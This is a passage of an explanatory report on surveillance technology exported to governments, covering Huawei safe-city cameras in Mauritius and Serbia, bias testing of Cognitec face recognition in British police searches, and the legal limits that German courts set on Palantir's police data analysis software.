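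Kasenally notes that Mauritius's data protection law has a reputation as one of the best in Africa. However, the law allows the prime minister to override its safeguards for "national security, defence or public security", which covers most uses of police cameras. She was writing when V-Dem ranked Mauritius among the ten countries moving fastest towards autocracy, and she feared that the cameras would help the government against its opponents, though her essay does not document a case in which they did.

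Her examples point to a different problem, which is that the public has no independent check on the logs and so cannot tell whether the cameras failed or the police chose which images to release. Members of parliament told her that when they asked the police for images of crimes in their constituencies, the police replied that the cameras were not working or that they could not get the images. The cameras also allegedly recorded nothing useful about the suspicious death of a ruling party agent in 2020.

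After a change of government in November 2024, the new prime minister, Navin Ramgoolam, told parliament in February 2025 that he had stopped a mass surveillance system, which he accused his predecessors of running, according to International IDEA's *Mauritius* (2025). The investigation into that system followed leaks of phone calls between politicians, journalists and diplomats, so it appears to have concerned intercepted communications. The street cameras stayed on, and the new government has sought more uses for them. In July 2026 officials were preparing to use them to catch speeding and phone use at the wheel, and possibly other offences later, according to Le Mauricien's *Sur les routes : Sévir contre les infractions grâce aux caméras Safe City*. Ramgoolam also told parliament that officials were considering cameras for a road underpass at Trianon, according to allAfrica's *Ile Maurice*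 (2026).

The Mauritian government is considering adding AI that would detect some traffic offences automatically. The lawyer Assadullah Durbarry argues in Le Defi Media Group's *Safe City et intelligence artificielle* that the 2017 data protection law no longer fits systems that analyse behaviour and contribute to automated decisions, and that a human should make the final decision. The proposal suggests that the "intelligent" traffic cameras in the 2017 contract do not yet detect these offences automatically, and it shows how a system's purpose can change years after the sale. Few people would object to catching a driver who is texting at 110 kilometres an hour, but traffic enforcement gives the police a reason to process every passing car, whereas a search for fugitives would single out a small number.

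Mauritius may also be less locked in to a single supplier than its first contract would suggest. In August 2026 Dev Sunassy, a member of the political group Linion Moris, asked the Financial Crimes Commission to investigate the renewal of the contract for the system's central software and servers. Citing a whistleblower, he alleges that two companies bid and that the authorities chose the more expensive offer, at an extra cost of about 700 million rupees (roughly $15 million), according to Le Mauricien's *FCC*. The newspaper does not name the bidders.

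### Serbia

Serbia's interior minister and police director announced in early 2019 that Huawei would supply 1,000 cameras for 800 locations in Belgrade, with software to recognise faces and number plates. The ministry had signed a partnership agreement with the company two years earlier. When SHARE Foundation, a digital rights group in Belgrade, asked for the procurement documents and the camera locations, the ministry withheld the documents as confidential and said it had no document listing the locations.

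For a while, the best public source on the system was a promotional case study on Huawei's website. It described trial cameras in Belgrade and explained how the Serbian police had become interested. A driver had killed a pedestrian in the city and fled to China, where police used a photograph to find him within days. After SHARE publicised the page, Huawei took it down. Volunteers in a campaign called Thousands of Cameras then began to photograph and map the cameras.

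Serbia had meanwhile adopted a data protection law modelled on European Union rules. Before an authority starts any high-risk use of personal data, it must write a data protection impact assessment that describes the plan, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to people and how the authority will reduce them. The ministry produced an assessment of the Belgrade cameras in September 2019, and SHARE and two other Serbian organisations criticised it in detail. In November the national data protection commissioner concluded that the assessment did not meet the requirements of the law, and questioned whether the police had a legal basis for this kind of surveillance.

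A revised assessment in 2020 did not settle the matter, because Serbia still had no law allowing biometric surveillance of public spaces. The ministry said that it was not using the face recognition function. In September 2021 it published a draft law on internal affairs that would have allowed such surveillance, but withdrew it within weeks after objections at home and from members of the European Parliament. A second draft followed in December 2022, and the government withdrew it the same month.

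At the end of 2022, Serbian police had the cameras but no law specifically allowing them to recognise passers-by in real time. This history doesn't show whether they are doing so in 2026, because the cameras remained in place and an operator can turn on face recognition in software without pedestrians noticing. The police have had more reason to use it since November 2024, when the collapse of a station canopy in Novi Sad set off the country's largest protests in decades. Even without a face recognition law, Serbian authorities have used other forms of digital surveillance, such as tools from the Israeli company Cellebrite on activists' phones.

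### Whether the cameras reduce crime

All three governments justified the purchase on public safety grounds. Mauritius Telecom's *About Safe City* gives the aims as improving public safety, reducing crime and speeding up emergency response. Roberts, co-author of the IDS report, accepts part of this argument. He says digital surveillance of terrorists and the most serious criminals can be justified, but he rejects the surveillance of everyone else to find them.

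He and his colleagues found "no compelling evidence" in any of the eleven countries that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime. Hardly anyone has measured the cameras' effect properly, so this finding does not establish that they have none. The institute's announcement goes further, saying that Zambia and Senegal have no terrorist threat or serious crime challenges. Wakabi's statement to CIVICUS that the two countries face relatively low terrorism threats is easier to defend.

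Better studies exist of ordinary camera systems elsewhere. Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh and colleagues reviewed 40 years of evaluations in *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019) and found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in areas with cameras, compared with similar areas without them. The effect was strongest in car parks. They found no significant effect on violent crime, which Ugandan police gave as their reason for buying the system. Most of the evaluations came from Britain and the United States, and few of the cameras had face recognition, so the result may not apply to Kampala. Still, a government could reasonably expect cameras to reduce car theft, but has little evidence that they would reduce murder.

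The slow installation in Mauritius would have been a good opportunity to test whether the cameras reduce crime. When 756 sites had cameras and more than 1,200 others were still waiting, researchers could have compared how crime changed around each group and checked whether it had moved a few streets away. They would have needed crime figures by neighbourhood and a list of installation dates. Police could also publish how many prosecutions relied on the footage, because cameras that don't deter crime may still help convict offenders. But those who claim the cameras reduce crime control nearly all the data that could test the claim, and auditors could not read the project's contracts.

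### Why outside checks worked better in Serbia

Huawei sold all three countries similar equipment with a similar pitch. Officials in Mauritius and Serbia withheld contract documents, and Wakabi places Uganda's purchase within a general pattern of opaque procurement. The countries differed more in what happened when outsiders objected.

| | Uganda | Mauritius | Serbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published price | $126 million | $465 million in 20-year leases | Ministry withheld the contract |
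| Known or planned use | Tracing suspects after protests | General police video, with traffic enforcement planned | General police video, according to the ministry |
| Who objected | Opposition parties, rights groups | Auditors, opposition politicians, some media | Data protection commissioner, rights groups, European politicians |
| What followed | Surveillance kept expanding | Auditors saw only extracts, and the project continued | Government withdrew two draft laws |

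Democracy alone does not explain why the cameras met stronger resistance in Serbia than in Mauritius. V-Dem classes Serbia as an electoral autocracy, while Mauritius, despite its recent democratic decline, has a long record of competitive elections and voted out its government in 2024.

Mauritians have resisted surveillance when they had something to respond to. The government introduced a smart identity card in 2013, and the University of Glasgow's *Mauritius case study* calls the public oversight that followed arguably the most impressive example in its research. In April 2021 the communications regulator published a plan to route all social media traffic through a government server, which would decrypt and archive it. The regulator received more than 1,500 submissions, local and foreign groups protested, and the government shelved the plan. Kasenally notes that the cameras went up in the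 same years with remarkably little debate.

In Mauritius, the social media plan began with a public consultation paper, while the safe city project began with a private bid and a remark in a budget debate. Serbian law required the ministry to write down what it intended to do with the cameras, which gave the commissioner a document to reject and campaigners a document to criticize. The draft laws did the same on a larger scale. Three countries are too few to prove that a compulsory public document made the difference, and Serbia's wish to join the European Union surely helped. But the explanation fits the differences between the countries and within Mauritius. It also suggests that exporters could attach a condition to sales barring face recognition until the buyer has published an assessment and an independent regulator has accepted it.

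## A German face recognition system in the British police database

British police identify suspects with face recognition software from Cognitec, a company in Dresden. The software searches the Police National Database, which holds records from all 43 forces in England and Wales and from Scottish, Northern Irish and specialist forces. Officers can compare a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera or a phone, with custody images, the photographs that police take of people they detain. There are about 19 million of these images, and forces run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. Police run these retrospective searches on stored pictures after an event, whereas the Buenos Aires system scanned people as they walked past.

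Germany and Britain are both democracies with working courts and data protection laws, so a repressive customer can't explain the problems with this system. Britain has also published the software's error rates by ethnicity and sex, which Buenos Aires never did. At one match threshold, the software wrongly matched Black women far more often than White men, but at a higher threshold it made no false matches.

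### The test

The error rates come from *Facial Recognition Technologies* (October 2025), an evaluation of version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. The Home Office commissioned the evaluation from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute. NPL used photographs that the Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022 to test a different product. The 401 volunteers, who came from acting agencies and the police cadets, posed for a custody-style photograph and for pictures taken with a phone and a digital camera, and nearly all also took selfies.

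NPL mixed the volunteers' custody-style photographs with about 180,000 "filler" images, real custody photographs of about 116,000 people. Asian, Black and White women and men each made up a sixth of the filler. In 3,513 searches, the database contained a photograph of the volunteer for the software to find. In another 3,914, NPL left the volunteer's photograph out, so any candidate the software returned was wrong.

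With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without one, it also returns its closest candidates when the person is not in the database, all of them false. The table shows the results at two thresholds. The last column estimates how many of 10,000 searches for people not in the database would return a false match at the 0.8 threshold, based on the false positive identification rate.

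| Volunteers | Right person returned at 0.9 (%) | Right person returned at 0.8 (%) | False candidates at 0.9 (%) | False candidates at 0.8 (%) | False lists in 10,000 searches at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 91.3 | 98.7 | 0.0 | 0.04 | 4 |
| Asian | 97.9 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 400 |
| Black | 86.9 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 550 |
| White women | 92.1 | 98.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| White men | 90.5 | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
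| Asian women | 96.9 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 300 |
| Asian men | 99.0 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 530 |
| Black women | 90.1 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 9.9 | 990 |
| Black men | 83.0 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 40 |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would remove all 990 false lists for Black women, but it would increase misses more for some groups than others. In 10,000 searches for Black men with a photograph on file, misses would rise from about 110 to 1,700, while for Asian men they would rise from about 40 to 100. A miss may let a guilty man go free and leave his victim without a conviction. Police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people, whose families would want a match.

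At a setting of 0.85, the software still returned the right person in 97.4 per cent of searches. The false positive rate was 0.2 per cent overall and 1.2 per cent for Black women, but NPL found that the differences between groups at this setting were not statistically significant. On these photographs, 0.85 looks like a good compromise.

The size of the gap at 0.8 is less certain than its existence. The rate for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be 5 per cent or 15 per cent. The White rate of 0.04 per cent is so low that it probably reflects a single false result. News reports that Black women were almost 100 times as likely as White women to be wrongly matched therefore depend on about one error among White women. It is safer to describe the gap as roughly ten percentage points. Finding no false matches in 3,914 searches at 0.9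 does not mean that none would ever occur.

### Why the rates do not carry over to 19 million photographs

The real database has about 100 times as many photographs as the test, and each extra photograph is another chance to find someone who resembles a stranger. In a simple model, each photograph has the same small, independent chance p of producing a false match. The chance of at least one false match among N photographs is then:

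1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is set to fit NPL's results at a threshold of 0.8, increasing N from 180,000 to 19 million raises the false positive rate from 0.04 per cent to about 4 per cent for White subjects, and from 9.9 per cent to nearly 100 per cent for Black women. The ratio between the two rates falls from about 250 to about 25. Simply multiplying both rates by the increase in N would leave the ratio unchanged and give an impossible rate of more than 1,000 per cent for Black women.

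The model is too crude to predict what happens in real searches. Many people have several photographs in the database, so the chances are not independent. The mix of people also differs, since Black women made up a sixth of the filler images but only about 1 per cent of the arrests in NPL's comparison figures, which cover the same three ethnic groups. Still, 1 per cent of 19 million photographs is 190,000, about six times as many images of Black women as the test contained.

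Most of the volunteers' photographs were sharp and well framed, whereas police often start with a poor image from a wall-mounted camera. Poor images change the scores of both true and false matches, so a threshold of 0.8 can give different error rates on a blurred still than on a selfie. NPL warns that police may need to adjust the threshold for poor images.

### Who bears a false match

If the software suggests the wrong person for a crime scene picture, someone whose photograph is in the database may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. Many of these photographs should no longer be there. Computer Weekly reports that a review by Scotland's biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, referred to "hundreds of thousands" of illegally retained custody images. Fraser Sampson, a former commissioner for England and Wales, estimated in 2023 that there were probably several million.

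The people police search for also affect who appears on the lists, since most false candidates share the sex and ethnicity of the person in the picture. NPL estimated this effect by assuming that police search for the same mix of people as they arrest. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 9 per cent of the top-ranked false candidates, compared with about 1 per cent of arrests. Asian men would make up 27 per cent, compared with 7 per cent of arrests, and White men 29 per cent, compared with 69 per cent. NPL kept the evenly balanced filler database, so the real disparity may be smaller. NPL concluded that whom police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

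### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, to reconstruct what followed. The council ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned potential matches fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the police reversed the decision the month after it was made.

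Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell the reporters which threshold the police now use, so NPL's results at 0.8 and 0.9 do not describe the situation before and after the change. The Home Office did say that, at the operational setting, the software returned the true match in over 99 per cent of NPL's searches. That rules out a threshold of 0.85 or higher, but fits many lower ones, or no threshold at all.

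The council's documents say the higher threshold "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" and that a "once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit. The police have a reasonable argument for accepting more false candidates. A trained operator checks every candidate, then an investigating officer checks again and is supposed to find other evidence before acting. If those checks work, a wrong candidate wastes a few minutes of police time, while a missed match could leave a rapist free to attack someone else. The Home Office says the algorithm makes no decisions and its results are intelligence, not evidence.

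Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and doubted that the argument would survive legal scrutiny. He added that wrong matches waste police time. The deputy commissioner of the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator about the bias despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

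Out of every 100 searches, about 42 that once produced candidates no longer did. Some of those candidate lists must have included the right person, but the reported documents do not give the number. Raising the setting from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7 correct matches in every 100 on NPL's photographs. The loss could be much larger on real police images, where true matches tend to score lower. Police could measure it by repeating searches for the culprits in solved cases at both settings and counting how many are found at each.

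They also need to know how well the human checks work, and recent evidence is discouraging. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, and some did not make enough further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found officers uploading pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

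These findings do not show that mistakes are common. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. But CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face comparison software, notes that police do not always log their searches. An innocent person could be investigated without learning that a face match was the reason, and the case would not appear in the statistics.

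CaraComp also cites an inspectorate figure that 74 per cent of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. That is higher than the 56 per cent before the 2024 change. The increase makes it unlikely that police went back to the stricter setting, but it does not prove that they loosened it further, because the two figures may not cover exactly the same searches.

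### What Cognitec could have changed

Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020, and by December 2025 it was selling version 5.9. Its marketing manager said that several upgrades had improved accuracy and "significantly minimized bias", according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec has an interest in saying so, but tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology give the claim some support. The false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9 per cent in a 2018 version to 0.5 per cent in one submitted in 2024.

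Those tests did not cover version 5.9 or British police photographs, so they cannot show how much an upgrade would have helped. They do suggest that the Home Office, as the buyer, was partly responsible for the bias in the British system, because it kept an old version in service while the developer sold newer ones. Police in New South Wales, Australia, licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011, never updated it, and stopped using it only in 2025.

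The article suggests that vendors or regulators could insist on time limits in contracts. A time limit would let the developer act on a known fault after the sale without access to anyone's watchlist. It would not determine where the threshold is set, which the police raised and lowered with no reported involvement from Cognitec.

### NEC and *Bridges v South Wales Police*

The Japanese company NEC supplies its NeoFace face recognition system to the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. Its use in South Wales led to the main British judgment on what police must do when a foreign developer keeps its methods secret.

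Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, objected to the force's use of live face recognition near him on a shopping street in 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition in 2018. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won on three grounds in the Court of Appeal in August 2020. The judges held that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. They also found that the force's data protection impact assessment was deficient and that the force had not met the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to eliminating discrimination.

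An expert witness for Bridges said face recognition can be biased if its training data are unbalanced. NEC would not release details of the data, which it regarded as commercially confidential. The judges found this understandable but held that it did not excuse the police. The equality duty belonged to the force and could not be delegated, so the force had to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software had an unacceptable racial or sexual bias. The force could not settle the question from its own alerts, because the system deleted the faces of people it did not match. That protected their privacy, but nobody could then count how many people of each group had walked past.

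The court did not find that NeoFace was biased, and it did not require NEC to disclose anything. South Wales Police had argued that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The judges held that this check was not enough, partly because people also make mistakes when they identify faces. The Home Office now relies on a similar human check to limit the harm from bias in the national database. But the ruling does not automatically make the 2024 threshold decision unlawful, because the duty to have "due regard" concerns how an authority decides. Police who have properly studied a bias may still be allowed to accept some of it if they can justify doing so.

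Police can measure a system's bias without knowing the developer's secrets. The Metropolitan and South Wales forces later had NPL test NEC's NeoFace, with results published in 2023. For live face recognition, NPL found no statistically significant differences by race, age or sex at thresholds of 0.6 or above, according to *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023), from Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy. The centre noted that ten Metropolitan Police trials between 2016 and 2019 had used a threshold of 0.55, where NPL's findings imply worse results for Black people. NEC's 0.6 cannot be compared with Cognitec's 0.8 or 0.9 because each company's software has its own scale.

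Officers choose whom to scan, so neither a better threshold nor equal error rates in NEC's system would remove the disparity in who is stopped. South Wales Police also use NeoFace on phones to check the identity of people they stop, and 24 per cent of those they scanned in 2025 were from ethnic minorities, compared with about 7 per cent of the local population and 11 per cent of people arrested. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), again relaying the Guardian, puts the total at 257 adults and 14 children. Those numbers are small and do not establish why officers chose each person, but the force itself said they raised "concerns about disproportionality".

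Some forces have responded more cautiously to possible bias than police did with the national database. Essex Police paused live face recognition after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

### The replacement algorithm and the planned law

The Home Office has bought software from Idemia, a French company, to replace Cognitec's. In December 2025 officials expected to begin operational testing early in 2026. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a Home Office announcement from November, now says forces can start using a new algorithm for retrospective searches in 2027.

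The announcement overstates the result when it describes the new algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The Home Office's separate *Summary* (2025) of NPL's Idemia test says that, at some settings, the software is highly accurate and shows no significant demographic variation. Cognitec's version 5.5 also had a setting, 0.85, at which NPL found no significant differences in false positives. Idemia's software may well make the choice easier, if police can use a fair setting without losing many correct matches. But the summary leaves later changes to the settings to the police "as a matter of operational policy", so forces that want more leads could ask for a lower threshold again.

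The government also plans to replace the present patchwork of rules with a specific law. The law would require independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, and create a watchdog that could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology. Ministers point to benefits as well, such as the 173 arrests that resulted from fixed live cameras in Croydon, south London, between October 2025 and March 2026, including those of suspects wanted for rape and kidnap.

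The Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules, had not reached Parliament by 17 November 2026. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) how it would define necessity and proportionality, and who would judge whether a particular use was effective and acceptable. A test before purchase would not have prevented the 2024 reversal, because police already had the test results when they lowered the threshold. The watchdog would need to know the setting in use, and forces would need to tell it before changing that setting.

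## Palantir software in German police forces

On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg. It held that parliaments must write the basic limits into law if police want to use software to search people's data before any danger is identifiable. Police in Hesse use Gotham, a program from the American company Palantir. British police, by contrast, raised and then lowered the match threshold of their face recognition software without a vote in Parliament.

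### What the software does

German police forces keep their records in separate systems built for different tasks. Hesse bought Palantir's Gotham in 2017 and runs it as hessenDATA, which automatically copies records from three of these systems. One holds law enforcement data, another holds data for future investigations, and the third is a case management system that covers almost everything the police deal with, including traffic accidents. The platform also draws on seized phones, call records, internal police messages and radio cell queries, which list the phones near a mast at a given time. The Bundesverfassungsgericht describes the platform in its 2023 judgment, *Automated data analysis*.

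DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023) gives the example of criminals who blow up cash machines. Suppose a witness to an explosion notes a car's number plate. An accident report on the same car names a passenger, whose phone number is stored in a phone police seized in another case. An officer could find these links by searching each system in turn, but Gotham can show them together within seconds. The passenger may belong to the gang, or may just have accepted a lift from a colleague.

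Hesse justified the system partly by citing the murders committed by the NSU, a neo-Nazi group, which had exposed how poorly police systems shared information. In December 2022 the state's interior ministry told the court that 2,099 people had access to the platform and that police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In about 12,000 of these, police used it to prevent expected crimes, and in the rest to avert a danger.

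According to *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026), Hesse was the first German state to buy Gotham. North Rhine-Westphalia, Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg followed, each with its own version and law. Bavaria's version, VeRA, searches tens of millions of entries, including details about witnesses. Hamburg copied most of Hesse's law in 2019 but had never used it when the court ruled.

### Why combining records is a new intrusion

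The German constitution protects a right to informational self-determination, which gives people some control over what others do with their data. One safeguard is purpose limitation, which requires an authority that collects data for one purpose to have a separate legal basis for using it for another. This applies even to data that the police obtained lawfully, the only kind that Hesse's law allowed them to combine.

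The court disagreed, reasoning that using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for already interferes with the right, and that combining databases can also produce knowledge that none of them contained. Software can assemble a profile of someone's movements, habits and relationships that officers could not compile by hand. Purpose limitation dates from a time when people did most of the linking, which limited how much data could be linked. The software is meant to remove that limit. The judges accepted this as a legitimate way to make policing more effective, but held that purpose limitation alone might no longer protect people enough.

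They also noted in the software's favour that a comparison takes seconds and that most of the people whose records it checks never face any consequences.

### Why both laws failed

Both laws let police analyse stored data in "justified individual cases" to prevent crimes on a list of serious offences. The court reviewed only this power. It dismissed as inadmissible the complaints about a second power, which allows analysis to avert a danger, so that power stayed in force.

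Neither law limited which databases the police could connect or whose data they could use. Someone who had reported a burglary or witnessed a car accident could therefore end up in an analysis. When the judges asked how police decided which case records were relevant, Hesse's interior ministry replied that nobody in those records was "uninvolved" in the police sense. The police did not label records by origin, so they could not reliably filter out material from intrusive surveillance.

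The laws also did not restrict the methods, and their wording allowed data mining, self-learning systems and predictions of how dangerous a person was. Hamburg had replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation" to rule out such uses, but the judges saw no significant difference between the two words.

Hesse argued that its police were more careful than the law required, because they used the platform only when they suspected a serious crime and expected similar ones. The court replied that it had to judge what the law permitted, regardless of what the police intended or what the technology could currently do. This principle suits software because an update can add a function that parliament never discussed.

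The court struck down Hamburg's provision at once. It let Hesse keep using its version until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under much stricter conditions. Police had to suspect a particularly serious crime, expect similar ones that would endanger lives or the security of the state, and explain each analysis in writing. They could not use data from phone taps, undercover officers or similarly intrusive methods.

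### What a valid law needs

The court required stronger grounds for searches that could be more intrusive. If a law does not limit the data and methods, police need at least an "identifiable danger" to something especially important, such as life, liberty or the security of the state. This means facts must point to a type of incident, a foreseeable period and particular people.

If the law greatly narrows the data and methods, police may search earlier to protect those same interests, or may act on an identifiable danger to somewhat less important ones. Purpose limitation alone may be enough if the software only finds faster what officers could realistically have found by hand. A parliament can therefore allow a powerful tool for rare emergencies or a limited one for more common use.

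Self-learning systems worried the judges because they can create their own search profiles, discriminate, and produce results that nobody can check. A law that allows searches before a danger is identifiable must expressly exclude self-learning systems. In other cases, police may use them only with special safeguards, which the court did not specify. The court also warned that private or foreign software might let outsiders read or manipulate data unnoticed.

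### From legal limit to configuration

Someone must configure the software to follow these rules. The table lists the court's requirements for searches made before there is an identifiable danger, with examples of how police could meet them.

| Choice | Legal requirement | Possible configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | The law or published rules define the datasets, and exclude data from bugged homes and hacked devices | Connect only permitted systems, and label sensitive records so the software can filter them out first |
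| Users | Only specific, qualified officers have access | Give each role its own access rights |
| Offences and grounds | The grounds match the severity of the intrusion, and officers give written reasons | Require a case number and an explanation before each search |
| Methods | The law excludes self-learning systems and limits automation | Switch off AI functions and cap the number of automatic matching steps |
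| Records | Documentation allows independent checks | Log each search, the data it used and the software version |

Parliament can leave technical details to the police, but the police must publish their rules. People rarely learn that police have analysed their data, so they rarely sue, and judges get few chances to correct mistakes.

Parts of the law passed by the Landtag Baden-Württemberg, the state's parliament, specify how the platform must work. An officer must start each analysis by hand, using search criteria from a specific case, and the platform may not connect directly to internet services. The law lists the police records that may be combined, and deals separately with call records and data from seized items. When the law was still a draft, the state's data protection commissioner, LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2025), questioned whether parliament was deciding enough of these details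 itself.

Hesse's rules leave much more to the configuration, according to *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026), an opinion that the Chaos Computer Club, a hacker association, submitted to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Hesse lists the kinds of data that police may combine, but the list covers most of what they hold, and other laws can widen it indirectly. Psychiatric hospitals in Hesse must now tell the police about some patients whom the hospitals consider a possible danger to others, and Kurz and colleagues warn that this information can enter the platform.

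According to the broadcasters NDR and WDR, Hesse still fed the same data into the system after the judgment but hid some results from officers. Hiding a result keeps officers from following up on a witness. But the software still processes the witness's record, which the court regards as an interference in itself, and an administrator could presumably make the result visible again by changing a permission. Disconnecting the database would be a firmer limit.

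Hesse's law requires the police to log who uses the application, but not what the software does with the data. An inspector could see that an officer ran a search on Tuesday but couldn't tell which records the software had combined to produce the answer.

The same broadcasters report that hessenDATA is used about 15,000 times a year, or 60 times per working day. Kurz and colleagues conclude that it has become an everyday tool. The annual figure is close to the 14,000 cases reported before the ruling, so the ruling does not seem to have reduced use much, although the two numbers may count different things. Neither number shows how serious the cases were or how often the software helped, and Kurz and colleagues know of no public evaluation.

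### New laws and court challenges

The 2023 judgment set off what Bäuerle calls a wave of legislation. Hesse rewrote its law that year and removed restrictions on AI in December 2024. The law still allows some preventive searches in serious cases. If police can run these searches before a danger is identifiable, dropping the AI restrictions is hard to reconcile with the judgment.

The Federal Constitutional Court is again considering Hesse's law. Singelnstein, a law professor who represented complainants in the first case, has filed a complaint against the 2023 version. The Green group in Hesse's parliament has challenged the December 2024 version before the state's constitutional court (Grüne Hessen, *Normenkontrollantrag*, 2025). The civil liberties organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) has brought a constitutional complaint against Bavaria's data analysis law.

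Some of the new objections go further than the 2023 judgment. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that permanently pooling the records of suspects, victims and witnesses is a serious intrusion even before anyone searches them, and that laws without storage limits are unconstitutional for that reason alone. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, make the more modest criticism that the court showed parliaments how to reduce the intrusion, above all by choosing fewer datasets, but parliaments have hardly done so.

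More laws are planned. Lower Saxony has drafted a data analysis power that Pfeffer (2026) called extremely intrusive in an expert opinion. She also writes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (2026) that such tools will regularly count as high-risk AI under European Union law.

At federal level, a government bill in the Bundestag would allow the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police to analyse data automatically. A second bill would amend the Code of Criminal Procedure to allow data analysis across separate investigations. This would fill a gap because, according to the 2023 judgment, police could not use Hesse's preventive power to prosecute crimes. The government marked the police bill as urgent when it went to the Bundesrat (2026), which represents the states, but on 20 October the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the powers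 as planned. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, objects that the drafts leave open how the police would prevent discrimination, keep humans in control and give people an effective legal remedy.

### Dependence on Palantir

Palantir says that it supplies software, while its customers control their data and decide who may use it and how. Hesse's experience supports part of this. State officials chose the databases, assigned the access rights and kept the police network off the open internet. State politicians wrote the law that the court rejected.

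Customers may not know exactly what their settings do. Palantir treats the software's inner workings as a trade secret, and its own staff maintain and update the system at the Hessian police, according to Kurz and colleagues. They cite no case of Palantir leaking German police data or altering a search, but they are concerned that the police could not easily detect it. Bavaria had the Fraunhofer Institute, a German research organisation, examine the source code of its version. The review cost €430,000, covered a single version and did not estimate how often the software produced false hits. Bavaria has not published the report.

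Police forces can also find it hard to stop using Palantir. Esposito and Egbert (2026) explain in *Palantir und digitale Souveränität* that a ready-made platform attracts forces whose own systems have grown complicated over many years, but then creates a new dependence. Hesse's chief police digital officer has warned of a "large capability gap" without Palantir. Kurz and colleagues say a medium-term exit is hardly feasible in practice, partly because links created in Palantir's own formats are difficult to move.

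In November 2026 North Rhine-Westphalia decided to replace Palantir. Celonis, a Munich company, won the Europe-wide tender on cheaper terms, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. Palantir, which had just lost the contract, criticised the choice and warned of security risks, Schmalenberg reported in *Polizeisoftware in NRW*. The decision weakens the claim that police cannot stop using Palantir, but the state's police will not switch until 2027, so it is too early to know how well their data and working methods will transfer.

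Other states are moving more slowly. Bavaria eventually wants a German or European replacement but says it cannot yet do without VeRA. Its contract ends in April 2027, and it can extend by a year up to four times. Baden-Württemberg plans to have Palantir's software ready by the end of 2026 while it looks into alternatives, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Trotz NRW-Ausstieg*.

A German vendor would reduce the risk of pressure from Washington, but it could keep its code just as secret. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026), in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates*, argue that proprietary systems from any country change police work because they remove bureaucratic delays that can also act as checks. Kelber (2026), in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat*, calls for open systems that independent experts can inspect and that are subject only to European law. Such systems would address both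 secrecy and foreign control, but the police would still have to decide which records to connect. Celonis's program will also gather and link details about a person from different databases, so switching vendors would do little for a witness in an accident report unless the state keeps that report out of the system.

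## Geedge Networks and the governments that bought its network surveillance

In September 2025 a group of newsrooms and rights organisations published findings from more than 100,000 internal documents of Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells national internet firewalls. The documents include support tickets, source code, test results and network diagrams, and offer a rare view of how a vendor adapts one product for several governments. By contrast, most public knowledge of Palantir's work for German police comes from courts, ministries and critics.

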